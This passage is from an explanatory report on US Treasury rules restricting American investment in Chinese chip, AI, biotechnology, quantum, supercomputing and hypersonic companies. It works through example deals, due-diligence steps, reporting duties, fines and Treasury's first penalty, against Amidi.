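The 1260H List is named after a section of the defence act for 2021. The Pentagon may include companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, or that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. This allows it to list large commercial companies such as Tencent, which runs China's most popular messaging app, and CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. It added both in January 2025.

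The Pentagon sometimes removes companies from its list of Chinese military companies. In December 2024 it removed AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching machines, about four months after the company sued. A removal could still come too late for an investor, because a start-up that loses its American backers during a funding round will not wait several months for them.

Rhodium Group and WilmerHale differ on which companies the proposal would cover. Rhodium Group writes that it would apply if the target "or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries" is on a list. WilmerHale's summary of the main changes describes a bar on investments in the listed companies themselves. Rhodium Group's version could cover many more companies than the list names, depending on how "affiliate" is defined. Tencent, for example, holds minority stakes in hundreds of businesses. American law usually treats companies as affiliates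 when one controls the other or the same owner controls both, which would exclude most of those businesses. A definition based on, say, a 10% stake would include many of them.

### A packaging company, with and without a listed affiliate

Suppose an American fund wants to pay $3 million for 10% of a company in Wuxi that puts simple washing-machine chips into plastic cases. The company is incorporated in China, so it has the required tie. The fund is buying shares in an unlisted company for more than $50,000, so no exception applies.

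If neither the company nor any affiliate is on a government list, the fund can buy the stake under either rule but must report it, because ordinary packaging is a listed technology.

Now suppose a holding company in Nanjing owns 60% of the Wuxi company and all of a radar manufacturer in Chengdu. The Wuxi company has never worked with the radar manufacturer, which is on the Pentagon's 1260H List.

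This makes no difference under the current rule. Rhodium Group reads the proposal as barring the fund from investing, because the same owner controls both companies.

| Situation of the Wuxi company | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No listings | Notifiable | Notifiable |
| Sister company on the 1260H List | Notifiable | Prohibited on Rhodium's reading |
| Sister company on the Entity List | Notifiable | Prohibited on Rhodium's reading |
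| Wuxi company itself on the 1260H List | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| Wuxi company itself on the Entity List | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| No listings, but it starts stacking memory chips | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The last row assumes that the proposal keeps the current ban on advanced packaging.

There is a reasonable argument for including sister companies. The Nanjing group could move the fund's money, and any engineers the fund helped recruit, from washing-machine chips to radar. If the rule applied only to listed companies, a military group could also set up a new subsidiary to take American money. But if a subsidiary has outside shareholders, its holding company cannot easily take cash out without also paying them their share. The argument is strongest when the listed company controls the target, and weakest when the two share only a distant owner, such as the Chinese state. If state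 ownership were enough, listing a single arms maker could make thousands of unrelated state companies count as its affiliates.

The fund would also need a chart of everything the Nanjing group owns. Subsidiaries of Chinese groups often have several English names, and the listed company may be three or four levels away from the target. Tracing the group's ownership could take weeks, compared with a few minutes to search the lists for the name "Wuxi".

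### Why chips would keep two tiers

Rhodium Group attributes the general AI ban to the technology moving too fast for a single benchmark. Chips also improve quickly, but they are easier to classify for several reasons.

Years of export controls have given Treasury ready-made limits for chips, such as entry 3A090.a, and most chip companies already know whether their chips exceed them. Rhodium Group notes that officials had long been reluctant to restrict biotechnology because they did not know how to define its "chokepoints" as precisely as they had for semiconductors.

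Outsiders can also check a chip without the maker's help by taking it apart, but they cannot find out how much computing went into an AI model by examining it. When Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, the Canadian firm TechInsights bought one, took it apart and identified the 7-nanometre process used to make its chip.

A fixed limit for chips does not loosen over time as a fixed limit for AI does. Developers can train an equally capable model with less computing each year, so capable models fall below an old threshold, but a processor with a score of 4,800 does as much arithmetic now as it did in 2020. As Chinese designers improve, more of them will make chips above the limit, and the ban will cover more companies without any action by Treasury. Companies can still engineer around the limit, as Huawei did by linking hundreds of weaker chips, but Treasury's answer is to ban investment in the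 links as well, rather than in every chip company.

Practical concerns probably play a part too. Nearly every electrical product contains a chip, and American companies such as Intel and Texas Instruments have long packaged and tested chips in Chengdu. A ban on all Chinese chip work would stop them from starting new lines there, even for the simplest products.

That last reason applies to AI as well. An AI system that coaches people on brushing their teeth seems unlikely to be more dangerous to the United States than the toothbrush chip. Yet under the proposal, an American could buy part of the company that designs the chip after reporting the deal, but could not buy part of a company that develops the AI system.

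The AI ban might also cover some chip companies that would otherwise fall under the reporting rule. Packaging plants photograph their products and use AI to spot cracks and bad connections. If the Wuxi company trained its own model to do this, it could count as a developer of an SI system, and the fund could not invest even though packaging itself is only notifiable. Chip designers increasingly use AI too. Unless Treasury exempts systems that companies build for their own use, more chip companies could move from the reporting tier into the ban every year without anyone deciding to expand it.

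### Is it worth collecting reports on older chips?

Older chips are still worth watching for security reasons. Weapons use many of them, and investigators who took apart Russian missiles fired at Ukraine found ordinary commercial chips inside. A plant that makes 28-nanometre chips also has many of the machines needed to make more advanced 14-nanometre ones, so investing in the first kind of plant can help build the second.

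Older chips can also give a country leverage over others. Nexperia, a Dutch-based company that makes cheap, simple semiconductor parts, produces many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of its chips in China. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the company, China blocked exports from its Chinese operations. Within weeks, a shortage of these parts forced Honda to stop production at a car plant in Mexico.

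Treasury's reporting requirement would not have prevented any of this, because it provides information but does not stop investments or create factories elsewhere. If reports showed American money moving into Chinese packaging, for example, Treasury could consider a ban before the United States became more dependent on it. Craig Singleton told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal lets investors know the government is watching which foreign technologies American money helps to develop.

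The reporting burden has been modest so far, judging by the roughly 100 notifications that the US Treasury has received for chips and AI together. If each had cost $20,000 in legal fees, the total would be about $2 million, which is trivial for an industry where a single factory can cost billions. But the cost would be proportionally higher for small investments, since $20,000 is 20% of a $100,000 investment and only 0.04% of a $50 million one.

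The proposal weakens the case for collecting reports on investments in every older chip, because it would ban investment in radiation-hardened chips and the semiconductors used in radar. The chips still subject to reporting would, on average, be less useful to an army. Treasury could still learn from reports about factories and equipment where production is growing and which plants might move to newer generations, but it would learn very little from a report that someone had bought 2% of a company that designs chips for toothbrushes.

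Treasury could keep the reporting requirement for fabrication, equipment and large packaging plants, and raise the minimum for small designers and testing companies from $50,000 to perhaps $1 million. It would lose some early information about start-ups that later become important, but it would learn about most of them when they raised more money. Its staff could then spend their time on more important filings.

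### The lists and the example deal

The Californian fund would also check the lists before buying 8% of the Singapore company. If the original model's training counts towards the compute threshold, the deal is notifiable, and an Entity List entry for the company would make it prohibited under the current rule. If only the fine-tuning counts, the entry would make no difference under the outbound rule.

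The fund should also look up the Shenzhen venture fund that owns 30% of the company. A 1260H listing for that shareholder would not affect the deal today. It would not matter under the proposal either, which would ban the purchase anyway because the company develops an SI system. Because the proposal would ban investments in AI and much of biotechnology outright, the list trigger would mostly affect investments in ordinary chip companies like the one in Wuxi.

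## Biotechnology, quantum, supercomputing and hypersonics

Congress required Treasury to add supercomputing and hypersonic systems, but biotechnology was Treasury's own choice. The COINS Act lets the department add technologies that enable a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, as the trade publication Inside BCI reports in *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026).

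Treasury could therefore narrow the biotechnology ban, or drop it, without disobeying Congress. The condition also gives critics a legal argument against the ban, because a cholesterol drug, for example, does not clearly enable any military capability.

### What the biotechnology ban would cover

The proposal would ban investment in companies that do any of the work listed below. The first seven rows are based on WilmerHale and the last on Inside BCI. The examples are invented.

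| Work | Example |
|---|---|
| Using biological systems to make or alter dangerous agents and toxins | A laboratory modifies anthrax bacteria |
| Using them to make energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants | A company engineers bacteria to produce an ingredient of rocket fuel |
| Using them to make new or high-performance materials | A company grows a coating that repairs itself |
| Using them to make or alter drugs, including vaccines and gene therapies | A company makes insulin in engineered bacteria |
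| Using them to make biofuels | A plant ferments maize into ethanol |
| Developing or producing brain-computer interfaces and their software | A start-up makes headsets that read brain signals through the scalp |
| Developing or producing biomanufacturing equipment | A factory builds the tanks in which drug makers grow cells |
| Developing or producing sequencing technology, bioinformatics tools or laboratory automation | A company makes machines that read DNA, software that analyses it or robots that handle samples |

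The proposal has no reporting tier for biotechnology. It also sets few technical limits in the field, so the ban on biofuels would cover fermentation methods that are more than a century old. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to start by requiring reports on biotechnology to learn about the risks, and to ban at most a few niche fields.

The drug category is broad. It applies when a company uses a biological system, or a component of one, to "modify, enhance, produce or control" a drug. But chemists make many pills without living cells, and a company that worked only this way might fall outside the ban, even though the proposal lists small molecules, the usual ingredients of pills. If the company used an enzyme for one step, the ban would probably apply. Investors will want a clearer definition, since whether a company uses an enzyme has nothing to do with how dangerous the drug is.

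Inside BCI also reports that the proposed $50,000 minimum applies only to notifiable deals. If so, small direct investments in Chinese biotechnology would not be exempt from the ban. The same would be true of AI, which would also have no reporting tier, so the $40,000 angel investment in a Beijing AI developer discussed earlier would be illegal after all. Wiseman and Tang, however, described the minimum as applying to the whole rule. Until Treasury settles the point, small investors who rely on that reading risk making a banned investment.

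### Treasury's reasons

*Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* quotes the risks that Treasury gives:

- the spread of biological weapons
- the development of brain-computer interfaces
- harm to American supply chains
- countries of concern building their own versions of technologies with military, intelligence and mass surveillance uses

These reasons support some parts of the ban much better than others. Dangerous toxins are an obvious target. Restricting equipment is reasonable too, because a tank that grows cells for a vaccine may also be able to grow bacteria for a weapon. Sequencing has been misused before. In 2020 the Commerce Department put two subsidiaries of the Chinese genetics company BGI on the Entity List over genetic analysis used in the repression of Uyghurs. Most drugs have no such connection to weapons or surveillance, so the main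 reason to include them is supply chains.

The ban on brain-computer interfaces has no exception for harmless uses, so it would cover a meditation headset as well as an implant for soldiers.

Treasury acknowledges that the restrictions could themselves harm national security if they "lead to significant public health risks" or hurt American businesses (Owens and Bettelheim, 2026, *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*). It has asked whether to limit the drug category to advanced or frontier technologies, how to define a biological system and whether the equipment categories need tighter boundaries, according to *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions*, a notice from MichBio, Michigan's biotechnology association. Inside BCI found no question specifically about brain-computer interfaces.

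### Two ways to buy the same drug

Suppose a developer in Suzhou makes an experimental cancer antibody in engineered cells, and a Boston drug company wants to sell the antibody outside China. The developer's shares are not publicly traded.

In the first version of the deal, the Boston company pays $60 million for the rights. It also promises further payments if clinical trials succeed, and a royalty on sales. The proposal would allow this licence. The Boston company has bought the right to use a product but owns no part of the Suzhou company, so it has not made an investment under the rule.

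In the second version, the Boston company pays $40 million for the same rights and $20 million for 5% of the developer's shares. Buying the shares is a covered deal, and the proposal would ban it because the developer uses a biological system to make a drug. The ban would also apply if the two companies set up a joint venture in Suzhou to develop the antibody.

The Suzhou developer receives $60 million either way, so the ban would do little to reduce its funds if the two sides can turn the share purchase into a larger licence fee. But shares would give the Boston company an interest in everything the developer does, including its next ten drugs, and a reason to help it succeed, while a licence gives it a reason to help with only one drug. This difference fits Treasury's worry about advice and contacts fairly well, though a licence from a famous drug company is also a strong signal to other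 investors.

Several common arrangements fall between these two:

| Deal with the Suzhou developer | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Licence for cash, later payments and royalties | Allowed |
| Licence plus 5% of the developer's shares | Share purchase prohibited |
| Joint company in Suzhou | Prohibited |
| Licence under which both sides share capital, assets or profits | Possibly prohibited |
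| New American company that licenses the drug and gives the developer 15% of its own shares | Unclear |

The fourth row follows an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, which MichBio summarizes. Two companies that share costs and profits may have formed a joint venture, even if their contract calls it something else.

The industry calls the company in the last row a "NewCo". American investors fund it, and it takes over development of the drug outside China. The capital goes to an American business, but the Chinese developer owns part of it, so Treasury might treat the arrangement as a joint venture with a Chinese partner. The investment firm RA Capital plans to ask Treasury to confirm that Chinese drug makers may receive minority stakes, according to *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. That request seems reasonable,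 at least where Americans control the new company and do the development work in the United States.

### How much business the ban would affect

Most large drug licensing deals would fall outside the proposal. The advisory firm Arcstone Strategy Group examined 56 China-related deals since January 2025 that involved at least $50 million in cash and equity, and found that at least nine, or 16%, had structures that Treasury might scrutinize, according to AsiaOne. Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact as Proposed US Curbs Cloud Equity* reports that Chinese drug makers signed overseas licensing deals worth $130 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, and that they expect the business to continue. Such totals usually include payments due only if a drug succeeds, so the cash that changes hands is much smaller.

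Arcstone's sample offers little evidence about venture capital, which funds companies by buying their shares. A young company with no drug ready to license needs investors to pay for its early research, and American funds would no longer be able to do so. Jasmine Choi, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expects a shift to narrower licensing deals at a later stage of development. American companies would then have less access to Chinese drugs early in development, when they are cheapest and could gain the most in value.

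The proposal has already changed some negotiations. Eric Liu of the investment bank Locust Walk told Reuters that Chinese clients were discussing replacing shares with licensing terms in two potential deals for early-stage cancer and autoimmune treatments. Samsara BioCapital, an American investment firm, had considered a joint venture with a Chinese company and is now unsure whether another structure would be profitable. The American proposal is not responsible for every delay. Liu attributed the pause in a gene therapy deal to export controls on drug technologies that Beijing proposed a week before Treasury published its draft.

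### The dispute over drugs

The industry mainly objects that the ban would cut Americans off from good science without stopping anyone else. Gerrish (2026) writes in *Trump can strengthen US biotech by getting restrictions right* that Chinese companies originated nearly half of the new molecules that entered human trials in the first half of 2025, compared with 17% a decade earlier. Ma Ya, a partner at the law firm Freshfields, told Reuters that the rules would give European companies an advantage in competing for Chinese drugs. C4IP (2026), a group that campaigns for strong intellectual property rights, warns that promising discoveries could go to America's foreign competitors.

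The exemption for licences weakens this objection. In Gerrish's example, Merck licensed a cancer drug from the Chinese company Kelun-Biotech in 2022, and the proposal would still allow a plain licence like that. But Merck also bought shares in Kelun-Biotech before the company went public, which the proposal would have stopped. The objection is stronger for early research and for purchases of whole companies. For example, a Swiss drug maker could buy the Suzhou developer that its Boston rival was barred from buying.

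Supporters of the ban reply that the danger is dependence on China. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, says that China has funded its biotechnology industry to control the world's drug supplies. John Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026) that American companies should not boost Chinese biotechnology while laboratories at home "go empty". Gerrish, who opposes the draft as written, agrees that China could use a lead in biotechnology as leverage in a crisis.

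The danger is plausible, but a ban on buying shares is a weak remedy. The rule does not cover supply contracts, so an American hospital chain could still buy all of its antibiotics from one factory in China. It also exempts licences, so licensing would continue to pay for Chinese research. If Moolenaar wants that money to go to American laboratories, the exemption defeats much of the purpose. He and the Democrat Debbie Dingell have introduced a separate bill, the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which would bring drug licences into the programme. MichBio notes that senators from both parties have introduced it too. That bill would address the supporters' complaint more directly, but the industry would object to it much more strongly.

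Jocelyn Ulrich of PhRMA, the main lobby group for large drug companies, wants Treasury to concentrate on "true national security concerns", such as advances usable in a bioweapon. A sensible version of this would keep the bans on toxins, explosives and the most sensitive equipment, and require only a report for investments in ordinary drugs, so Treasury would learn which Chinese developers Americans were funding.

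Narrowing the biotechnology ban would not help every drug developer. Many now train AI models to design proteins or choose molecules, so the proposal's separate ban on companies that develop AI systems would still apply to them. Drug companies that comment only on the biotechnology section may overlook this.

### The list of biotechnology companies of concern

The defence law that contained the COINS Act also contained the BIOSECURE Act. Davis Polk's *US updates outbound investment rule adopts BIOSECURE Act* explains that businesses may not rely on certain Chinese firms' biotechnology products or services in their work on federal contracts. The White House budget office must publish a list of these "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, a year after the law was signed.

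Treasury also wants to use the list in the outbound rule, where a listing would turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. This would make little difference to biotechnology, because the proposal has no notifiable biotechnology deals, but it would matter for a listed company that also works in another field. For example, if a listed maker of DNA sequencers also designed simple chips for its machines, an American would be barred from investing in its chip business instead of only having to report the investment.

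The list could affect licences indirectly. An American drug company might license a molecule that a listed Chinese laboratory knows how to make, then find that it could not use that laboratory for work on its federal contracts.

### Quantum technology, supercomputers and hypersonic systems

The proposal would change much less in these areas, partly because the current rule already bans nearly all covered quantum deals. The current limits below come from Treasury's 2024 final rule.

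| Field | Current rule | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | Bans investment in companies that develop them or produce their critical components | Little |
| Quantum sensors | Bans investment if the sensors are for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | The limit by use stays |
| Quantum networks | Bans investment if the networks link quantum computers, secure communications or serve military, intelligence or mass surveillance uses | Little |
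| Supercomputers | Bans investment above a performance limit, under the heading of semiconductors | High-performance computing becomes a sector of its own, and links between processors become notifiable |
| Hypersonic systems | No category | New sector |

Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. Quantum sensors measure things such as gravity and magnetic fields very precisely. A navy could use them to navigate without satellites, and a hospital to scan brains. Under the proposal, an American could invest in a Chinese company that made only the brain scanner. If the company put the same sensors into a headset that let paralysed patients control a computer, the investment would be banned, because the headset would be a brain-computer interface.

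Supercomputers are nominally a new sector, but the current rule already bans investment in companies that develop, install, sell or produce machines able to do 100 quadrillion calculations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Roughly 1,500 Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips from 2022, would in theory reach the 64-bit limit. The Act lets Treasury set new limits for the sector, so investors in companies that build large computers should check the figures in the final rule.

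Hypersonic systems are the only entirely new field that Congress required. Flying at five times the speed of sound has few civilian uses so far, and missiles that can manoeuvre at that speed are hard to shoot down. Much of China's hypersonic work is done in state institutes that do not seek American venture capital, but some private companies do it too. The Beijing company Space Transportation, also known as Lingkong Tianxing, planned a hypersonic passenger plane and then unveiled a hypersonic missile in November 2025. The current rule has no category for such a company's aircraft or missiles, and adding hypersonics closes that gap at very little cost to American investors.

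## Checking a deal, reporting it and paying for mistakes

An American investor who signs a contract with a Chinese company in December 2026 may have to follow a different rule by the time the deal closes. When the current rule began, Treasury applied it to deals completed on or after 2 January 2025, even if the parties had signed them earlier. If Treasury handles the next change in the same way, the results will be as follows:

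| What the investor does | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
| Signs and closes in December 2026 | Current rule |
| Signs in December 2026 and closes after the new rule takes effect | Probably the new rule |
| Closes under the current rule and later discovers a problem with that deal | Current rule |
| Buys a convertible note now and converts it after the new rule takes effect | Probably the new rule for the conversion, unless the final text exempts older notes |
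| Makes a second payment for more shares, under an older contract, after the new rule takes effect | Probably the new rule, unless the final text exempts older contracts |

The final rule may repeat the current rule's exemptions for some older commitments, including conversions of notes bought before the starting date, but an investor who signs now cannot rely on that.

Suppose the Californian fund agrees to pay the Singapore company $3 million in January 2027 for 4.8% of its shares and $2 million in June for another 3.2%. If the new rule takes effect in April and does not exempt older contracts, the fund will have promised a payment it may not lawfully make. It can avoid this by paying the full $5 million and receiving all the shares in January, or by agreeing to make the second payment only if it is legal.

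### What the investor has to know

An investor breaks the current rule only if it knew, or should have known, the facts that made the deal prohibited or notifiable. The US Treasury's 2024 text covers three kinds of knowledge. The examples use an invented drone software company in Hangzhou that sells to the Chinese army.

| Kind of knowledge | Example |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge that something is true or is substantially certain to happen | The founder tells the investor about the army contract |
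| Awareness of a high probability | The founder will not name any customers, but the company's brochure shows soldiers using its product |
| Reason to know | The investor never asks about customers, although the company announced the contract on its website |

Under the "reason to know" standard, investors can't protect themselves by staying ignorant. If an investor does not make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal, Treasury may treat it as having had reason to know what it failed to find out. An investor that checks properly but is deceived by a forged customer list has not broken the rule.

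American sanctions are stricter, since a bank can owe a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned person even if it did not know who the person was. That is easier to justify for sanctions because the government publishes the names and a bank can search for them in seconds, while an outbound investor usually has to work out for itself whether a company is a covered foreign person.

The COINS Act provides for a public list of such companies, which would spare investors from checking the best-known ones individually. But Arnold & Porter points out that the list would not be comprehensive, so investors would still have to make their own inquiries about companies that are not on it.

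### Making a reasonable and diligent inquiry

Treasury looks at what the investor did before the deal closed. It considers the questions the investor asked, the promises it obtained or tried to obtain in the contract, and its use of public records, commercial databases and any private information it could get. It also considers whether the investor ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided finding something out.

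For a company like the one in Singapore, an inquiry might look like this:

| What to find out | Where to look | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company works | Company registers, office leases, staff lists, job advertisements | Hundreds of other companies share its Singapore address |
| Who owns and controls it | Shareholder register, side agreements, Chinese company records | A shareholder will not name its own owners |
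| What it develops | Product demonstrations, code, patents, research papers | It describes itself as an invoicing company but is hiring experts in face recognition |
| Who uses its products | Contracts, customer lists, Chinese government tender notices | Its largest customer appears only under a code name |
| How much computing it used | Training records, bills for rented chips | The bills are far too large for the model it describes |

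The fund can check the training compute against the Singapore company's bills for chip time. The company's fine-tuning took 3.6 × 10²¹ operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The job should have taken one chip about 9 million seconds, or 2,500 hours. If the company had paid for 2.5 million chip-hours, it could have done a training run with a thousand times as much compute, and the fund would need an explanation.

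The fund should also ask for several promises in the contract:

- a statement that the company does no work for armies, intelligence services or mass surveillance
- a duty to tell the fund before it starts any listed work
- a duty to help the fund answer questions from Treasury
- a right for the fund to sell its shares back if the statement turns out to be false

These promises support the inquiry but cannot replace it. If the company promises it has no police customers but a Shenzhen police tender notice lists it as the winner, the fund has reason to know the promise is false.

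The fund should keep its questions, the answers, dated copies of its searches and a note explaining its conclusion. The current rule requires investors who file a report to keep a copy and the supporting documents for ten years. Investors who decide no report is necessary have even more reason to keep these records, which may be their only proof that they checked.

### When the company will not answer

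A Chinese company may refuse to answer an investor's questions for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or complying with Chinese data law. Treasury still counts evasive answers, silence and a refusal to make contractual promises as warning signs. The investor should try to find the missing fact elsewhere and then work out what difference it could make.

Suppose a Beijing company has published a chatbot with 30 billion parameters, intended for ordinary office work, but will not disclose how many tokens it used in training. The formula for training compute gives the number of tokens at which the model would cross each threshold:

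- reporting: 10²³ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.56 trillion tokens
- ban: 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 56 trillion tokens

A model of this size almost certainly needed more than 0.56 trillion tokens to be competitive. It probably needed far fewer than 56 trillion, since Alibaba used 36 trillion for the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B. So the investor can reasonably conclude that the deal is notifiable, report it, and explain on the form which figure is missing.

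That solution works only if the unknown fact decides whether the investor must report the deal. If the company will not reveal whether it works for the army, the deal could be prohibited, and reporting it would not make it lawful. In that case, the investor should not invest.

The proposal would no longer let investors in AI and biotechnology report a deal when in doubt. An investor who could not tell whether a travel app's maker "develops" an AI system would have to give up a possibly lawful deal or risk a violation.

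### When the investor finds out too late

An investor may learn after closing that a company was doing listed work at the time of the deal. Under the current rule, an investor that gains actual knowledge of such a fact must report it to Treasury promptly and within 30 calendar days. This applies even if the deal would have been prohibited. The investor has to say what it learned and when, describe the checks it made before the deal, and explain why those checks did not reveal the fact.

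Suppose the Californian fund buys its stake in January 2027 and learns on 10 May that the company had been selling surveillance agents to the police since 2026. The fund has until 9 June to report this. The current rule still governs the purchase, even if the new one has taken effect by then.

If its inquiry was good enough, the fund did not break the rule by buying the shares. But Treasury will consider whether it was when reading the explanation, and a fund that kept no record of its searches will have trouble showing that it was.

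If the company instead had no police customers in January and won its first one in April, the original purchase generally stays lawful, unless the fund knew when it invested that the company planned to sell to police. The fund could not buy more shares after April.

### Filing a report

The US person that makes the investment files the report through Treasury's online portal. An American parent files for a foreign entity it controls. If two American funds invest in the same round, each has its own duty to report.

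The deadline for reporting a deal is 30 calendar days after it closes. Investors can file before closing, but must then update the report within 30 days of closing if anything important has changed.

The current form covers:

- the investor and a contact person
- the commercial reason for the deal
- the price, how the investor calculated it and the closing date
- the shares, votes and board seats that the investor and its affiliates will hold
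- the Chinese company, including its owners and its place in any larger group
- the listed technology, its known uses and its known users

The chief executive or another authorized person must certify that the information is accurate and complete. If some of it is unavailable, the investor must explain why and send it within 30 days if it later becomes available. The investor also has 30 days to correct an important mistake after discovering it.

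The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) treats failure to answer a follow-up question as a possible violation in itself. Treasury generally keeps the reports confidential but can share them with Congress, other US agencies and allied governments in some circumstances.

An investor who files a report does not have to wait for permission and will not receive a clearance letter. If Treasury asks no questions, the investor is still not protected from a later finding that the deal was prohibited.

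### Asking for Treasury's view or for an exemption

The COINS Act requires Treasury to create a process for giving investors non-binding feedback on planned deals. Treasury can answer confidentially or publish the answer as guidance without naming the parties, according to Pillsbury. According to Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities*, the question must be whether the deal would be a covered transaction in a *prohibited* technology. Under that wording, an investor could ask whether a travel app's maker falls under the AI ban, but Treasury would not have to say whether a simple chip deal had to be reported.

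A favourable answer would be good evidence that the investor had acted carefully, though Treasury could still change its mind, especially if the investor had left out an important fact. After an unfavourable answer, the investor would find it very hard to claim that it had no reason to know of a problem. By asking, the investor would also alert Treasury to a deal it might otherwise never notice. A fund may therefore decide not to ask if its case is weak, or if its case is strong enough without Treasury's answer.

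Speed will matter too, since a start-up choosing among several investors is unlikely to wait three months for Treasury to answer one of them. Published answers could help more people than confidential ones, because thousands of investors could use the same explanation of, for example, whether an app that calls another company's model counts as an SI system. Treasury has published more than 50 answers to common questions about the current rule.

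An investor whose deal is clearly covered can ask for a national-interest exemption. Under the current rule, Treasury consults the Commerce and State Departments and considers the deal's effect on critical American supply chains, defence production, technological leadership and national security. For example, an American defence supplier might need an exemption to buy out a Chinese joint venture partner that controls the only source of a component.

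Treasury said in 2024 that it expected to grant such exemptions only in exceptional circumstances. An ordinary venture fund is unlikely to get one by arguing that its deal is harmless, because the exemption is for deals that serve the national interest. This matters more under the proposal, because if Treasury bans investment in every developer of an SI system, it will have to turn down many harmless deals or use the exemption much more freely than it intended.

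### How Treasury finds deals that nobody reported

Treasury investigates deals using public information, reports from other investors, tips and material from other government agencies, and it can issue subpoenas. Its inquiry into Benchmark's investment in Manus became public only a month after Benchmark led a $75 million funding round there, according to Foreign Investment Watch (2025), a trade publication. News coverage probably made that deal easy to find, but most small purchases get no coverage.

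The COINS Act also directs Treasury to look for covered deals that investors did not report, where information is reasonably available. It authorizes $150 million a year for the programme in the 2026 and 2027 fiscal years, though Congress may provide less. At the present rate of about 57 reports a year, the full amount would be roughly $2.6 million per report. Treasury cannot need that much to read them, so searching for missing reports could become a large part of the work. Ryan Majerus told Wiseman and Tang that he expected the changes to be "more enforcement-minded".

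### Fines, prison and forced sales

The maximum civil fine under the current rule is a fixed sum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance*. US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised the fixed sum for inflation, from $368,136 to $377,700 according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025). The notice applied only until 14 January 2026, but Treasury's enforcement page lists no later one.

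| Investment | Twice its value | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $80,000 | $377,700 |
| $92,478 | $184,956 | $377,700 |
| $1 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The fixed sum applies to every deal below $188,850, so the maximum fine is largest, relative to the investment, for the smallest investors. Somebody who invests $40,000 could owe more than nine times that amount, while a fund that invests $5 million could owe twice its investment. These limits apply to each violation, so an investor who fails to report a deal and then lies about it could owe more.

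Criminal penalties require a willful violation, meaning roughly that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. Treasury cannot prosecute, so it has to refer the case to the Justice Department.

Treasury can also cancel a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell its stake. This matters because a fine may not discourage a very profitable deal. If a fund illegally bought a $5 million stake that grew to $100 million, it could pay the maximum civil fine of $10 million and still be $85 million ahead.

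But a forced sale does not undo the investment. If the fund bought new shares from a Chinese company and later sold them to a Shanghai investor, the company would keep the original $5 million. The sale would end the American fund's involvement, Treasury's main worry, but by then the fund might already have made introductions that helped the company. Cancelling the purchase could in theory require the company to return the money, but Treasury has little power over a company in China.

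#### Reporting one's own mistake

An investor that discovers a violation can reduce its fine by disclosing the violation before Treasury learns of it. The investor can send a short initial disclosure and add details after investigating. Treasury generally gives no credit if someone else has already informed the government, if the disclosure is false or seriously incomplete, or if the investor made it only because of a subpoena or another legal duty. A whistleblower's report does not count as the investor's disclosure.

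An investor that missed a deadline should send a full disclosure with the late report, because the report was compulsory and may earn no credit by itself. Treasury also considers how senior the people involved were, whether they hid anything, how long they waited, how much harm the deal did and whether the investor has fixed the problem. It expects to let investors present their side before it imposes a fine.

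### The first penalty

In July 2026, the US Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 over its subsidiary's unreported $92,478 investment in Noematrix. According to Treasury's notice, the subsidiary was a Chinese fund. Amidi is also the parent of Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley firm that supports start-ups.

*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a news site's version of the press release, dates the investment to 19 April 2025. If the deal closed that day, the report was due by 19 May 2025. Treasury found the deal through its regular monitoring and fined Amidi about fifteen months after the investment.

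Noematrix makes models and software that let robots interpret their surroundings and do physical work in warehouses, homes and food processing. Treasury did not accuse the company of any wrongdoing. The investment was lawful, but Amidi's offence was failing to report it.

The fine was 53% of the $377,700 maximum and 2.2 times the investment. Twice the value of the deal was $184,956, so Treasury could impose a fine this large only because of the fixed sum. The fine seems heavy for a small, lawful investment made less than four months after the rule took effect. But Amidi runs a business that invests in start-ups and could be expected to know the rules. Amidi also probably could not claim credit for coming forward, because Treasury found the deal on its own.

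Treasury has not explained how it arrived at $200,000 (方, 2026, *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*), so it is impossible to say which of these considerations mattered. Its sanctions office usually publishes the factors that raised or lowered a fine. Had Treasury done the same here, other investors could have seen how much an early confession reduces a fine.

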